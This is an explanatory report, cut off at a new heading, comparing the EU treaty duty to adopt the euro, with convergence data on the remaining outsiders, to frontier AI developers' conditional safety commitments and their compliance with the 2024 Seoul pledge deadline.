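# Conditional pledges without a deadline: the euro adoption duty and AI developers' safety commitments

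## What the euro states and the AI developers promised

A conditional pledge is a promise to act once a stated condition holds. Five members of the European Union (EU), Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden, are bound by such a pledge to adopt the euro once they pass a set of economic and legal tests. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have likewise promised that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, they will have matching safeguards in place.

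Neither kind of pledge has a deadline, and in both cases the state or company that made the pledge can influence whether its condition is ever met. The euro duty dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, so there are decades of evidence about how states act on such a promise, whereas the AI pledges are about three years old.

### The duty to adopt the euro

Twenty-one of the EU's 27 member states use the euro, according to the *Convergence Report 2026* (2026) by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The duty on the others rests on three articles of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU). Under Article 119, the activities of the member states and the Union "shall include a single currency, the euro". Article 139 defines a "Member State with a derogation" (a temporary release from a rule) as one that the Council of the EU, where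 national ministers vote, has not yet found to fulfil the conditions for adopting the euro. The status has no expiry date, so a state keeps it until the Council decides otherwise. Until then, the state is exempt from some rules, including the coercive remedies for excessive deficits. Article 140 sets out the conditions and the procedure for ending the derogation.

Denmark negotiated an opt-out that exempts it from the duty itself, and the procedure can start only if Denmark asks. The other five states have no such right. At least one legal scholar, Usher, has nevertheless described the final stage of monetary union as voluntary for states without an opt-out. Eva Indruchová rejects that reading in *European Union Member States Outside the Euro Area* (2013), arguing that these states are obliged to join and to do whatever joining requires.

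The European Commission (2022) wrote that every EU state except Denmark had legally committed to adopting the euro, but that each country decides its own path and "no timetable is prescribed". The European Central Bank's *FAQs on EU enlargement and Economic and Monetary Union (EMU)* also say that new members have no pre-set timetable. The timing was left open because the states that joined the EU in 2004, 2007 and 2013 did not meet the conditions on arrival, and their accession treaties gave them time to adjust.

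Article 140 contains four convergence criteria and a separate legal test. *Protocol (No 13) on the Convergence Criteria*, annexed to the treaties, sets out the details (EUR-Lex, 2016). The last column below is an interpretation of how each test works and has no legal standing.

| Test | What the state must show | How much the state controls |
|---|---|---|
| Price stability | Average inflation over the past year at most 1.5 percentage points above that of the best-performing EU states (three at most), on a sustainable footing | Some; energy prices and other states' inflation matter too |
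| Public finances | No Council decision in force that the state has an excessive deficit | A good deal, through its own budget |
| Exchange rate | At least two years in the exchange rate mechanism, ERM II, without severe tensions and without devaluing on its own initiative | Whether to apply; the existing participants must agree |
| Long-term interest rates | Average over the past year at most 2 percentage points above that of the same states | Little directly; bond markets set the rate |
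| Legal compatibility | National law, including the central bank's statute, that fits the EU treaties | Nearly everything; its parliament writes the law |

The public finance test is looser than the limits people usually quote, a deficit of 3% of GDP and public debt of 60%. The Council of the EU's *How to join the euro area* lists both as conditions, but the protocol requires only that no excessive deficit decision be in force. The ECB's *Convergence criteria* explains that the debt rule allows debt above 60% if it is falling towards that level at a satisfactory pace.

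### How the moving limits work

The limits for inflation and interest rates have no fixed value. The Commission and the ECB recalculate them for each report, starting from the three EU states with the lowest inflation. For the June 2026 reports, which used data for the twelve months to May, those states were Cyprus (0.9%), France (1.2%) and Denmark (1.6%). The inflation limit is their average plus 1.5 points:

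(0.9 + 1.2 + 1.6) ÷ 3 + 1.5 = 2.73, or 2.7% after rounding.

The interest rate limit uses the same three states, whether or not their borrowing costs are low. Their long-term rates were 3.1%, 3.5% and 2.6%, and the margin is two points:

(3.1 + 3.5 + 2.6) ÷ 3 + 2 = 5.07, or 5.1% after rounding.

A state's target therefore depends on other countries' economies, which can include those of countries with an opt-out, as with Denmark here. The two institutions may drop a country from the calculation if special circumstances have pushed its inflation far below everyone else's, but they dropped none in 2026. The ECB (2026) reported that Hungary, Poland and Romania exceeded both limits. All three were also under an excessive deficit procedure.

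### ERM II

ERM II ties a currency to the euro at an agreed central rate and lets it move up to 15% either side. If the currency reaches either limit, central banks in principle intervene automatically and without limit, but they can stop if intervention threatens price stability. *The European exchange rate mechanism (ERM II) as a preparatory phase* (Dorrucci, Fidora and colleagues, 2020) describes membership as a trial period in which markets test the exchange rate and the government has to show that its policies can support it.

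The treaty makes two years in ERM II a condition of adopting the euro, but ERM II itself rests on a 1997 resolution of the EU's heads of government and on agreements outside the treaty. Under that resolution, participation is "voluntary", although states with a derogation "can be expected to join". A state has to apply, and the finance ministers of the euro area, the ECB, and the minister and central bank governor of any other participating country must then all agree. Since 2018 the existing members have also expected applicants to enter close cooperation with the ECB's banking supervision and to carry out a list of policy commitments before joining. The two years cannot begin unless the state chooses to apply.

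Czechia passes the economic tests for adopting the euro. Its inflation averaged 1.9% in the year to May 2026, well under the limit. Its deficit was 2.1% of GDP in 2025, the Council has issued no excessive deficit decision against it, and its long-term interest rates were below 5.1%. The European Commission nevertheless concluded that Czechia does not fulfil the conditions. The koruna is outside ERM II, and the law on the Czech central bank does not fully meet the requirements on independence and the ban on financing the government, among other points. The Czech parliament could fix the law, and the government could apply to join ERM II, whenever they chose. Sweden also passes the economic tests and stays out of the euro by remaining outside ERM II and keeping its central bank law incompatible. None of the five states was in ERM II in June 2026, and none had fully compatible law. Hungary,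 Poland and Romania failed every test, but their failure on these two was at least partly a choice.

### Who reports and who decides

Under Article 140 of the TFEU, the Commission and the ECB must each report on these states at least once every two years, or sooner if a state asks. If the Commission judges a state ready, it sends the Council a proposal. The euro-area states then have six months to make a recommendation by qualified majority. The Council consults the European Parliament, the heads of government discuss the case, and the Council decides. Finally, the euro-area states and the joining state unanimously set a permanent conversion rate.

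Bulgaria, the latest country to join, asked for an assessment in February 2025, received the Council's approval that July, and adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. Once a state has met the tests and wants to join, the formal steps can therefore take less than a year.

### If-then commitments for AI

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer states which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Much of the template came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to settle five things in advance:

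- **Limits:** which observed capabilities would make it unsafe to carry on.
- **Protections:** which safeguards would contain the risk.
- **Evaluation:** how the developer would catch the warning signs early.
- **Response:** whether it was prepared to pause if the safeguards were late.
- **Accountability:** how outsiders could check all this, including any later changes to the policy.

METR's example was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could not reliably stop users from getting such help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who had them could get round the restrictions. If it could not protect them well enough, it would have to secure them as far as possible and build no more models with that capability until its security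 improved. METR presented these measures as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough on their own.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) the same month. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels. The chatbots of 2023 appeared to be at level 2, and a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would reach level 3 and require stricter safeguards. Anthropic initially left level 4 and above undefined because it considered them too far from the systems that existed then.

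Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, set out its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Most policies now call capability X a capability threshold; Karnofsky called it a "tripwire". His example was a model that could advise a malicious actor, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of such a model would have to make sure that determined users reliably failed to get this advice and that terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

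A conditional pledge needs no date, which is part of its appeal. Karnofsky argued that people who think the capability is imminent and people who doubt it will ever arrive can accept the same pledge, because the doubters can expect it to involve little beyond running tests.

The results of those tests are much harder to interpret than an inflation rate. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment and see whether they could produce and release a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers have mostly relied on easier substitutes, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Low scores on easy tests are reassuring, but high scores leave the level of risk unclear. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

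The early policies also differed in how firmly they tied specific responses to specific levels of risk. OpenAI's framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, graded risk from "low" to "critical". It allowed deployment only if the risk was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and further development only if it was "high" or below. Google DeepMind's framework named critical capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case. The practice still spread. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

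### Threshold pledges and competitor-contingent pledges

The promises described so far are threshold pledges, in which a developer commits to having a particular safeguard in place if its model reaches a particular capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a clear example, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That condition concerns only the company's own model and safeguards.

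A competitor-contingent pledge also depends on what other companies do. A developer might promise to pause at a given capability level only if the other leading developers pause too, or only while it is ahead of them. Anthropic moved toward such pledges in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

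Concern about competitors was present from the start, though in another form. In its 2023 text, METR suggested that developers include an escape clause, a provision that lets the pledger suspend the promise in stated circumstances. A company could keep scaling if it believed that others' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. With an escape clause, the company must hold back by default until it openly invokes the exception, whereas under a competitor-contingent pledge it has no obligation until its rivals' conduct or position satisfies the condition.

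### Influence over the condition, and who assesses it

The euro duty and the threshold pledges both depend on a condition, set no date, and leave the pledger with influence over the condition. A state can put off the euro by not amending its central bank law or by staying out of ERM II. A developer is unlikely to avoid reaching a capability threshold in the same way, since it sells increasingly capable models. It can instead influence the condition by writing the threshold, choosing the tests and deciding what the results mean.

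EU institutions assess states with a derogation, whereas frontier developers mostly assess themselves. Under Protocol 13 the Commission supplies the statistics, the Commission and the ECB publish separate verdicts, and the Council decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the leading developers' frameworks had become fuller but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clarity about who decides. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires expert external review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, although the company said at the time that its current models did not yet require it and that it was running pilots.

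## Which states kept the euro pledge, and how long they took

Since May 1998, 15 states have held a derogation, and 10 of them have adopted the euro. That month, EU leaders chose the first 11 countries to use the currency and found that Greece and Sweden did not yet meet the conditions. Every country that has joined the EU since then has held a derogation from the day it joined. The count excludes Denmark and the United Kingdom, an EU member until 2020, because both negotiated opt-outs.

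The last column gives the number of years each state has spent with a derogation. For the five states still outside the euro, the count runs to early December 2026.

| State | EU entry | ERM II entry | Euro adoption | Years with a derogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | Jan 1981 | Jan 1999 | Jan 2001 | 2.7 |
| Slovenia | May 2004 | June 2004 | Jan 2007 | 2.7 |
| Cyprus | May 2004 | May 2005 | Jan 2008 | 3.7 |
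| Malta | May 2004 | May 2005 | Jan 2008 | 3.7 |
| Slovakia | May 2004 | Nov 2005 | Jan 2009 | 4.7 |
| Estonia | May 2004 | June 2004 | Jan 2011 | 6.7 |
| Croatia | July 2013 | July 2020 | Jan 2023 | 9.5 |
| Latvia | May 2004 | May 2005 | Jan 2014 | 9.7 |
| Lithuania | May 2004 | June 2004 | Jan 2015 | 10.7 |
| Bulgaria | Jan 2007 | July 2020 | Jan 2026 | 19.0 |
| Romania | Jan 2007 | Never | Not yet | 19.9 |
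| Czechia | May 2004 | Never | Not yet | 22.6 |
| Hungary | May 2004 | Never | Not yet | 22.6 |
| Poland | May 2004 | Never | Not yet | 22.6 |
| Sweden | Jan 1995 | Never | Not yet | 28.6 |

Ten of these 15 states have therefore kept the pledge, although Greece did so on budget figures that it later revised. Eight adopted the euro within ten years of taking on the duty, and Lithuania took a few months longer. Of the other six, only Bulgaria has joined since. On average, about one in 13 of the states still outside the euro adopted it each year during their first 11 years with a derogation, and about one in 70 did so each year after that. States that wanted the euro tended to adopt it early, leaving mostly states that did not want it or could not manage it, so the wait itself need not have caused the drop.

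Only Greece and Slovenia adopted the euro within three years of taking on the duty, which is about how long today's frontier safety policies have existed. A count at that stage would have shown two of 15 pledges kept, instead of the ten kept to date. The conditions in the AI pledges may be met sooner, though, because the treaty makes every euro candidate spend two years in ERM II, while a developer's next model can reach a capability threshold within months of the last one.

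Entry into ERM II is the best predictor in the table. All ten adopters went through it, and no state with a derogation has entered and then failed to adopt the euro, though Lithuania needed ten and a half years. This pattern is partly due to selection, since the existing participants can turn away a country that looks unready. But a government that applies also makes a public promise about its exchange rate, and investors can punish it for breaking that promise.

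### What separates the two groups

By 2005, a year after eight post-communist countries had joined the EU, their governments already disagreed about how soon they wanted the euro. The political scientist Juliet Johnson (2008) called the Baltic states, Slovenia and Slovakia "pacesetters" and Poland, Czechia and Hungary "laggards". Johnson argues that the smaller countries wanted rapid adoption because they judged that its domestic benefits outweighed its costs. General attitudes to Europe do not explain the difference, since all eight countries had wanted EU membership.

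Population size still largely separates the states that have adopted the euro from those that haven't. All five outsiders have more than nine million inhabitants, and Greece is the only one of the ten adopters that does. A small economy usually trades a larger share of its output, so exchange-rate swings hurt it more, and it benefits less from setting its own interest rates.

Smaller states also tended to have currencies already fixed to the euro. Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria ran currency boards, under which the central bank must exchange the national currency for euros at a fixed rate and hold the reserves to do so. Latvia had a fixed peg. Such a country has already given up most of its control over interest rates, so it gives up little more by adopting the euro, and it removes the danger that the peg will break. Poland, by contrast, has let its currency float since 2000, and Czechia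 since the late 1990s. Their central banks set interest rates to hit an inflation target, and would lose that tool if they adopted the euro.

The 2009 recession cut output by more than 14% in each of the three Baltic countries and put their currency pegs under severe strain. Outside economists advised them to let their currencies fall, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw advantages in a devaluation, which would have made exports cheaper but could have delayed the euro by years. The three governments kept their exchange rates fixed and cut spending instead. To find out why, Dandashly and Verdun (2020), in *Euro adoption policies in the second decade*, drew on 20 interviews from the three countries in October 2009. Finance ministry officials wanted to be closer to the core of Europe and did not want to waste the credibility they had built by defending the pegs. Many households and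 firms had also borrowed in foreign currency, and a devaluation would have made those loans harder to repay. The officials were justifying a policy they were carrying out at the time, so the interviews are better evidence of their reasoning than of what might have changed their minds.

The Baltic states adopted the euro despite public opposition. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey that Dandashly and Verdun cite, 58% of Latvians were unhappy that the euro would replace their currency and 30% were happy. Estonians were also against it, by 54% to 37%, and Lithuanians by 47% to 42%. In 2004, according to *The Future of the Economic and Monetary Union*, support for the euro was above 55% in Hungary and Slovenia, 40% in Czechia, and close to 30% in Latvia and Poland. Yet Hungary is still outside the euro, while Latvia has used it since 2014. Public opinion did not decide which countries joined, though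 it may still matter where a government is looking for a reason to wait.

A peg was not necessary either, since Slovakia had a managed float and joined in 2009. Czechia, the other half of the former Czechoslovakia, postponed the question indefinitely. Pechova (2012) argues in *Legitimising discourses in the framework of European integration* that standard accounts of monetary policymaking do not easily explain the difference, because the two countries had such similar institutions and economies. Dandashly and Verdun (2015), in *Boarding the Euro Plane*, compare the same pair and attribute the difference mainly to domestic politics.

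*Joining the Euro Area*, Dandashly and Verdun's study of all ten countries that joined the EU in 2004, concludes that fast adoption requires a willing government, a weak opposition, a central bank that favours the euro, and no domestic institution able to block it. The approach builds on earlier work by Kenneth Dyson and Kevin Featherstone, who stressed the constitution, the central bank and the finance ministry. The list fits the record, but it is easy to find four conditions that fit ten cases in hindsight, and "a willing government" comes close to restating what needs explaining.

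The condition about institutions that can block adoption is easier to check. Lithuania's constitution gave its central bank the exclusive right to issue banknotes, and parliament removed the clause in 2006. Estonia's central bank recommended a constitutional amendment, but the constitutional court found that the country could adopt the euro without one. Poland's constitution still conflicts with the EU treaties, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority in the lower house, so a eurosceptic opposition can block the change even when the government is willing to make it.

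Relations between central banks and governments also differed. In all three Baltic states, both favoured the euro and worked together. *The New EU Countries and Euro Adoption* (2013) describes continuous struggles in Hungary and Czechia between political leaders and more pro-euro central banks over the banks' independence. Yet these states had accepted some European monetary rules. Epstein and Johnson (2010) point out that central and eastern European countries widely made their central banks independent in the 1990s, and that many resisted only later, over adopting the euro.

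### The dates that four governments announced and dropped

The treaty sets no date, but all four central and eastern European states still outside the euro have named target dates. In its 2003 strategy, Czechia expected to adopt the euro in 2009 or 2010. Hungary aimed for 2008 and then for 2010. In September 2008, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, named 2011 as the target, and the government soon moved it to 2012. Romania planned on 2014, then 2019, and then 2024.

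The euro area's debt crisis gave governments a reason to wait. GlobalCapital's *Euro Accession* reported at the time that opposition to the euro in Poland had risen from under 40% to 60% within two years, and that Polish, Hungarian and Czech policymakers had moved their targets to the end of the decade. By 2018 most of the remaining outsiders had stopped naming dates. Kudrna (2018), in *Different Sides of the Same Coin*, described the earlier target dates as "half-hearted".

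Some of these dates were probably never firm plans. Governments outside the euro regularly send the Commission convergence programmes, and *The New EU Countries and Euro Adoption* notes that such official documents cannot openly discuss rejecting the currency. A government that did not want to join could therefore put a distant date in its programme while its ministers said something else in speeches.

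A state that misses its target date is not necessarily a laggard. Estonia postponed its target in 2006, after the Commission and the ECB had turned Lithuania down over inflation, but it kept planning to join at the first possible opportunity and adopted the euro in 2011. Estonia was already in ERM II when it missed its date, whereas none of the four had applied to join.

### Unable or unwilling

Dandashly and Verdun (2018) write that Czechia, Hungary and Poland have at different times been "laggards by default or laggards by choice". A state lags by default if it tries to meet the tests and fails, and by choice if it could meet them but does not try. In *Eurozone Enlargement Frozen* (2015), Kałan and Toporowski similarly distinguished countries unwilling to join from those unable to.

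The European Commission's assessment of June 2026 shows how far each of the four is from passing.

| Test | Limit | Czechia | Hungary | Poland | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, year to May 2026 | 2.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| Excessive deficit decision in force | None allowed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deficit in 2025, share of GDP | 3% (reference value) | 2.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
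| Average long-term interest rate, year to May 2026 | 5.1% | 4.5% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| ERM II | Two years | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| National law | Compatible | No | No | No | No |

Czechia, like Sweden, passes every economic test and is therefore a laggard by choice.

Poland missed the inflation limit by 0.2 points and the interest rate limit by 0.3. Both gaps could close in an ordinary year, and the Commission expects Poland's inflation to fall below the limit by the end of 2027. The deficit is a much bigger obstacle. It rose from 3.4% of GDP in 2022 to 7.3% in 2025 as the government spent more on defence, social benefits and public sector pay, and the Commission forecasts that it will still be 6.3% in 2027. The Council has given Poland until 2028 to correct the deficit.

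Romania is the clearest example of a country that has fallen behind without choosing to. Its inflation was more than three times the limit, partly because of its efforts to reduce its budget deficit. In 2025 the government raised value added tax and excise duties to shrink a deficit that had reached 9.3% of GDP. The tax increases and the end of a cap on household electricity prices pushed inflation up in the second half of the year. Progress on the deficit test therefore moved Romania further from meeting the inflation test, at least for a while. It has until 2030 to correct its deficit.

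Over longer periods, it is harder to separate states that cannot qualify for the euro from those that choose not to join, because a government that waits while it could qualify may leave its successor unable to. Kudrna observed in 2018 that the countries then outside the euro, including Bulgaria and Croatia, had never been closer to meeting the economic criteria, but that most had never been further from committing to join. Hungary, Poland and Romania did not join during that period. By 2026, after the pandemic, the energy shock and larger deficits, they failed every economic test.

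The central European states outside the euro were under little economic pressure to hurry. Darvas (2019), in *With or without you*, concluded that they could do well with or without the euro, but thought they should join anyway because they had made a legal commitment.

### How Croatia and Bulgaria got in

After Lithuania adopted the euro in 2015, no other country did so for eight years. Bulgaria declared its interest in joining in 2018 and Croatia in 2019, and both entered ERM II on the same day in July 2020. Croatia then took the shortest possible route, spending two and a half years in the mechanism before adopting the euro in January 2023. The euro was already widely used there, which, according to Kudrna, made Croatia keener than the others.

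Bulgaria's path was slower, although its currency board had in effect tied the lev to the euro since 1999. Bulgaria was the first country to face the stricter terms set in 2018 for joining ERM II, the exchange-rate mechanism that countries must join before adopting the euro. Its commitments covered six areas, including banking supervision, insolvency law, measures against money laundering and the management of state-owned companies. The ECB examined six Bulgarian banks in 2019 and found that two needed more capital. Bulgaria joined ERM II two years after declaring its interest.

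Politics and inflation then delayed Bulgaria's entry. The country held seven parliamentary elections between April 2021 and October 2024, and it dropped its January 2024 target for adopting the euro. In the Commission's regular assessment of June 2024, the only economic test it failed was inflation, which had averaged 5.1% against a limit of 3.3%. Once inflation had come down, the government requested the special assessment of 2025 rather than wait for the next regular one, due in 2026. By April 2025 the average was 2.7%, just under the limit of 2.8%, and Bulgaria passed.

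Bulgaria only partly fits Dandashly and Verdun's list. Few Bulgarian governments of those years lasted long enough to carry a policy through, and a eurosceptic party had a sizeable bloc in parliament. But the larger parties continued to agree on adopting the euro. Central European Times' *Central Europeans Share Mixed Feelings Towards the Euro*, written before Croatia joined, found that Bulgarian politicians on both the left and the right endorsed the euro despite a looming government crisis. Because the exchange rate was fixed and Bulgaria was already in ERM II, a new cabinet could continue the plan without deciding on it again.

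### Hungary after the April 2026 election

Hungary comes close to testing how much political will matters. The treaty duty, the criteria and the state of the economy were the same before and after April 2026, but the government changed. Péter Magyar won decisively, ending Viktor Orbán's 16 years in power, according to Advance.hr's *Mađarska nakon Orbana cilja euro* (2026). By June, Prime Minister Magyar was aiming to meet the criteria around 2030. He said that polls showed a public consensus for the euro, but conceded that the process would not be easy, as trend.at's *Ungarn will Kriterien für Euro-Beitritt etwa 2030 erfüllen* (2026) reported. Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the meetings of euro-area finance ministers, promised support but would not comment on the timing.

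Hungary's long-term interest rate fell from 7.1% in March to 5.7% in May, before the new government had changed any policy. The European Commission attributes the fall to the election result, though the March peak also reflected the war in the Middle East, and lower inflation had been pulling the rate down before that. In May, Hungary's long-term rate was 0.8 percentage points above Czechia's. By mid-November, the gap between their ten-year bond yields was 0.2 to 0.3 points, a finance ministry official said in Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Seeks Credible Euro Adoption Timetable* (2026). Since Czechia passes the interest rate test, Hungary could soon be close to passing it too.

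The central bank also announced in September that it would lower its inflation target from 3% to 2.5% from 2028, partly to help the country qualify for the euro. The new government does not deserve all the credit, because the bank had begun the review behind the decision at the start of the year, according to Xinhua's *Hungary's central bank to lower medium-term inflation target to 2.5 pct* (2026). But the euro plan played a part in the review, Haász (2026) reported in *Az MNB szerint nemcsak idén, hanem 2027-ben is 3 százalék alatt maradhat*. The bank's governor, Mihály Varga, who was finance minister under Orbán, now cares more about adopting the euro successfully than quickly, according to Popa (2026) in *După Bulgaria, și Ungaria se pregătește să adopte euro*.

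Hungary's government now expects a deficit of 7.5% of GDP in 2026, about twice the original target of 3.7%, and blames election spending and poor contracts under its predecessor. It plans to reduce the deficit to 4.9% in 2027, 4% in 2028 and below 3% by 2030 (Barabás, 2026, *Long Road to Fiscal Discipline, and Possibly the Euro*). Over the same period, it wants to cut taxes for low earners, double family allowances and raise public sector pay. It would cover part of the cost with a wealth tax, higher taxes on large companies and savings from less corruption. The savings are the hardest part to predict. Fitch, a credit rating agency, expects a deficit of 5.4% in 2027, half a point above the plan, but thinks Hungary could meet the euro criteria by 2030.

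Hungary has not yet committed to a date for adopting the euro. The finance minister, András Kármán, said in October that the country could potentially adopt it in 2032 if it met the conditions by 2030. The budget programme published on 28 October includes the 2030 goal but no date for joining, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Targets Euro-Entry Conditions by 2030 With 2.8% Deficit Goal* (2026). In mid-November the finance ministry was still working on a timetable it could keep.

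A 2032 entry would leave Hungary almost no room for delay. On Bulgaria's calendar, with a favourable assessment in June and adoption the next January, Hungary would need the assessment by June 2031 and ERM II membership by June 2029. Zoltán Kurali, a deputy governor of the central bank, gave a similar schedule in Népszava's *A MNB alelnöke szerint legkorábban 2032-re lehet euró Magyarországon* (2026), with ERM II entry by early 2029 and the euro on 1 January 2032 at the earliest. The existing ERM II participants would then have to admit a country whose own plan puts the previous year's deficit at 4% of GDP. ERM II has no formal deficit limit for entry, but the participants can refuse. Budai (2026), in *2032-ben jöhet az euró, a költségvetés már erre a menetrendre épül*, describes a different order, in which Hungary first brings its deficit below 3% and then spends two years in ERM II. If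 Hungary entered after the 2030 budget year ended, those two years would run into 2033.

Hungary also still has to change its laws. The Commission found that its central bank law does not meet the requirements on the bank's independence, the ban on financing the government and the bank's integration into the euro system. The constitution names the forint as the official currency, so parliament would have to amend that too, by a two-thirds majority. The government plans to set up a working group with the central bank in 2027 to prepare for ERM II. Hungary's next parliamentary election is due in 2030, before the country could adopt the euro on any of these schedules, and a new government could decide not to continue.

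## What a deadline changes

Hungary set its own 2030 goal and can drop it, but the countries that founded the euro had to work to a treaty date of 1 January 1999. All but two of the states without an opt-out qualified in time, though some governments passed the budget tests with temporary measures. Sixteen AI developers had a similar deadline, having promised to publish frontier safety policies by February 2025. Most of them published something, but many of the documents had little substance.

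### The start date in the Maastricht Treaty

The treaty gave the euro two chances to start (clause reproduced in CVCE's *Article from the Treaty on European Union relating to the convergence criteria*, 2012). By the end of 1996, the heads of government had to decide whether a majority of member states met the conditions and whether to go ahead. If they had still set no date by the end of 1997, the currency would start on 1 January 1999 without any further decision, even if only a minority of states met the conditions. The heads of government would then have until 1 July 1998 to confirm which states qualified.

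In November 1996 the newspaper European Voice reported that finance ministers had formally decided against starting the single currency in January 1997, the first possible date. They had acknowledged for more than a year that the timetable was impossible, but the treaty required them to record a decision. The Commission had found only Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands ready. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 December 1996* (1996), 12 of the then 15 member states had excessive deficits.

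Sixteen months later the Commission recommended 11 states for the euro: Belgium, Germany, Spain, France, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Austria, Portugal and Finland (CORDIS, *Commission recommends 11 Member States for single European currency*, 1998). EU leaders confirmed the list in May 1998, and the euro started on the default date. Of the 13 states without an opt-out, only Greece and Sweden did not join then.

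That is much faster than the record since, in which 10 of 15 states have adopted the euro over 28 years. The comparison overstates the deadline's effect, because the founders included the countries that had designed the currency and most wanted it. But the default also changed what a reluctant government had to do. To stop the euro from starting in 1999, it would have had to get the treaty changed, whereas a state with a derogation can put off adoption by doing nothing. Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Romania later announced target dates with no such default, and missing them had no consequences.

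The date applied to the currency and did not force any particular state, such as Sweden, to qualify for it.

### What governments did to qualify in time

Italy got its 1997 deficit under 3% of GDP partly through temporary measures, including a one-off "tax for Europe" that it later partly refunded. The economists Momigliano and Rizza conclude that without such measures the deficit would probably have been over the limit, and Italy would then very likely have missed the 1998 list. They also find that Italy relied on temporary measures at least as much in the years after the deadline.

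Italy was not unusual. *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe* (Koen and van den Noord 2004) documents a decade of one-off measures and creative accounting by European governments. The published version reports that governments were more likely to use these methods when the deficit rules became more binding, and that the debt thresholds had a similar but weaker effect. A slide presentation by Koen and van den Noord quotes a retired statistician on one such accounting decision: "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it". It also mentions a failed German plan in 1997 to use the Bundesbank's gold.

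Governments passed the debt test by reading it generously. Belgium and Italy each had public debt of roughly 120% of GDP in 1997, twice the reference value. The treaty doesn't define the "satisfactory pace" at which such a debt must fall. A country that started at 120% and cut its debt by two points of GDP a year would need 30 years to reach the 60% reference value. The European Commission's *Euro 1999* (1998) nevertheless recommended both countries for the euro. The Bundesbank (1998) gave the German cabinet a separate opinion, but started from the figures in the Commission's report and in a parallel one by the ECB's forerunner.

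The treaty set no minimum number of members for 1999, so EU leaders could have applied the debt test strictly and started the euro without Belgium and Italy. But because of the deadline, they could not wait a few more years to see whether the two countries' debts kept falling, and they admitted both.

Even without a deadline, any numerical limit gives a government that wants to meet it a reason to make its accounts look better than they are. Greece had no treaty date to meet when it joined the euro in 2001, and it later revised its budget figures. A deadline adds to the pressure because the government cannot take another year to get under the limit through lasting measures.

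### The Paris deadline for AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The text, which AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered undertakings on assessing and managing severe risks and sets one deadline. Before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, the companies were to show how they had met the commitments by publishing a safety framework.

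The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, graded all 16 companies when the deadline passed. It judged that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The Midas Project (2025) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. Its grades cover the content of the frameworks as well as their publication, so a company could publish on time and still fall short. Meta, for example, was among the ten that had not fully met the commitments.

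Elon Musk's company xAI was late by its own account as well as the watchdog's. It published a draft in February 2025, which Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as largely placeholders. It then missed its own 10 May deadline for the final version, as Çelebi's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025) reported. In July it released its next major model, Grok 4, without a safety report, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). The fuller version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), is dated 20 August, six months after the summit.

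By December 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, according to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies had signed since Seoul, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, had published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 from 20 signatories. The total was still 12 in March 2026, when Williams and Freund counted Anthropic and 11 others in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, 17 months after the deadline.

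The deadline can account for at most seven of the ten policies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written theirs before they signed. Some of the other seven companies might have published anyway, but the timing suggests that the summit mattered. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025.

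Unlike the Maastricht clause, the Seoul text had no provision for a missed deadline. Mistral and Z.ai missed the deadline and remain signatories.

### The parts without a date of their own

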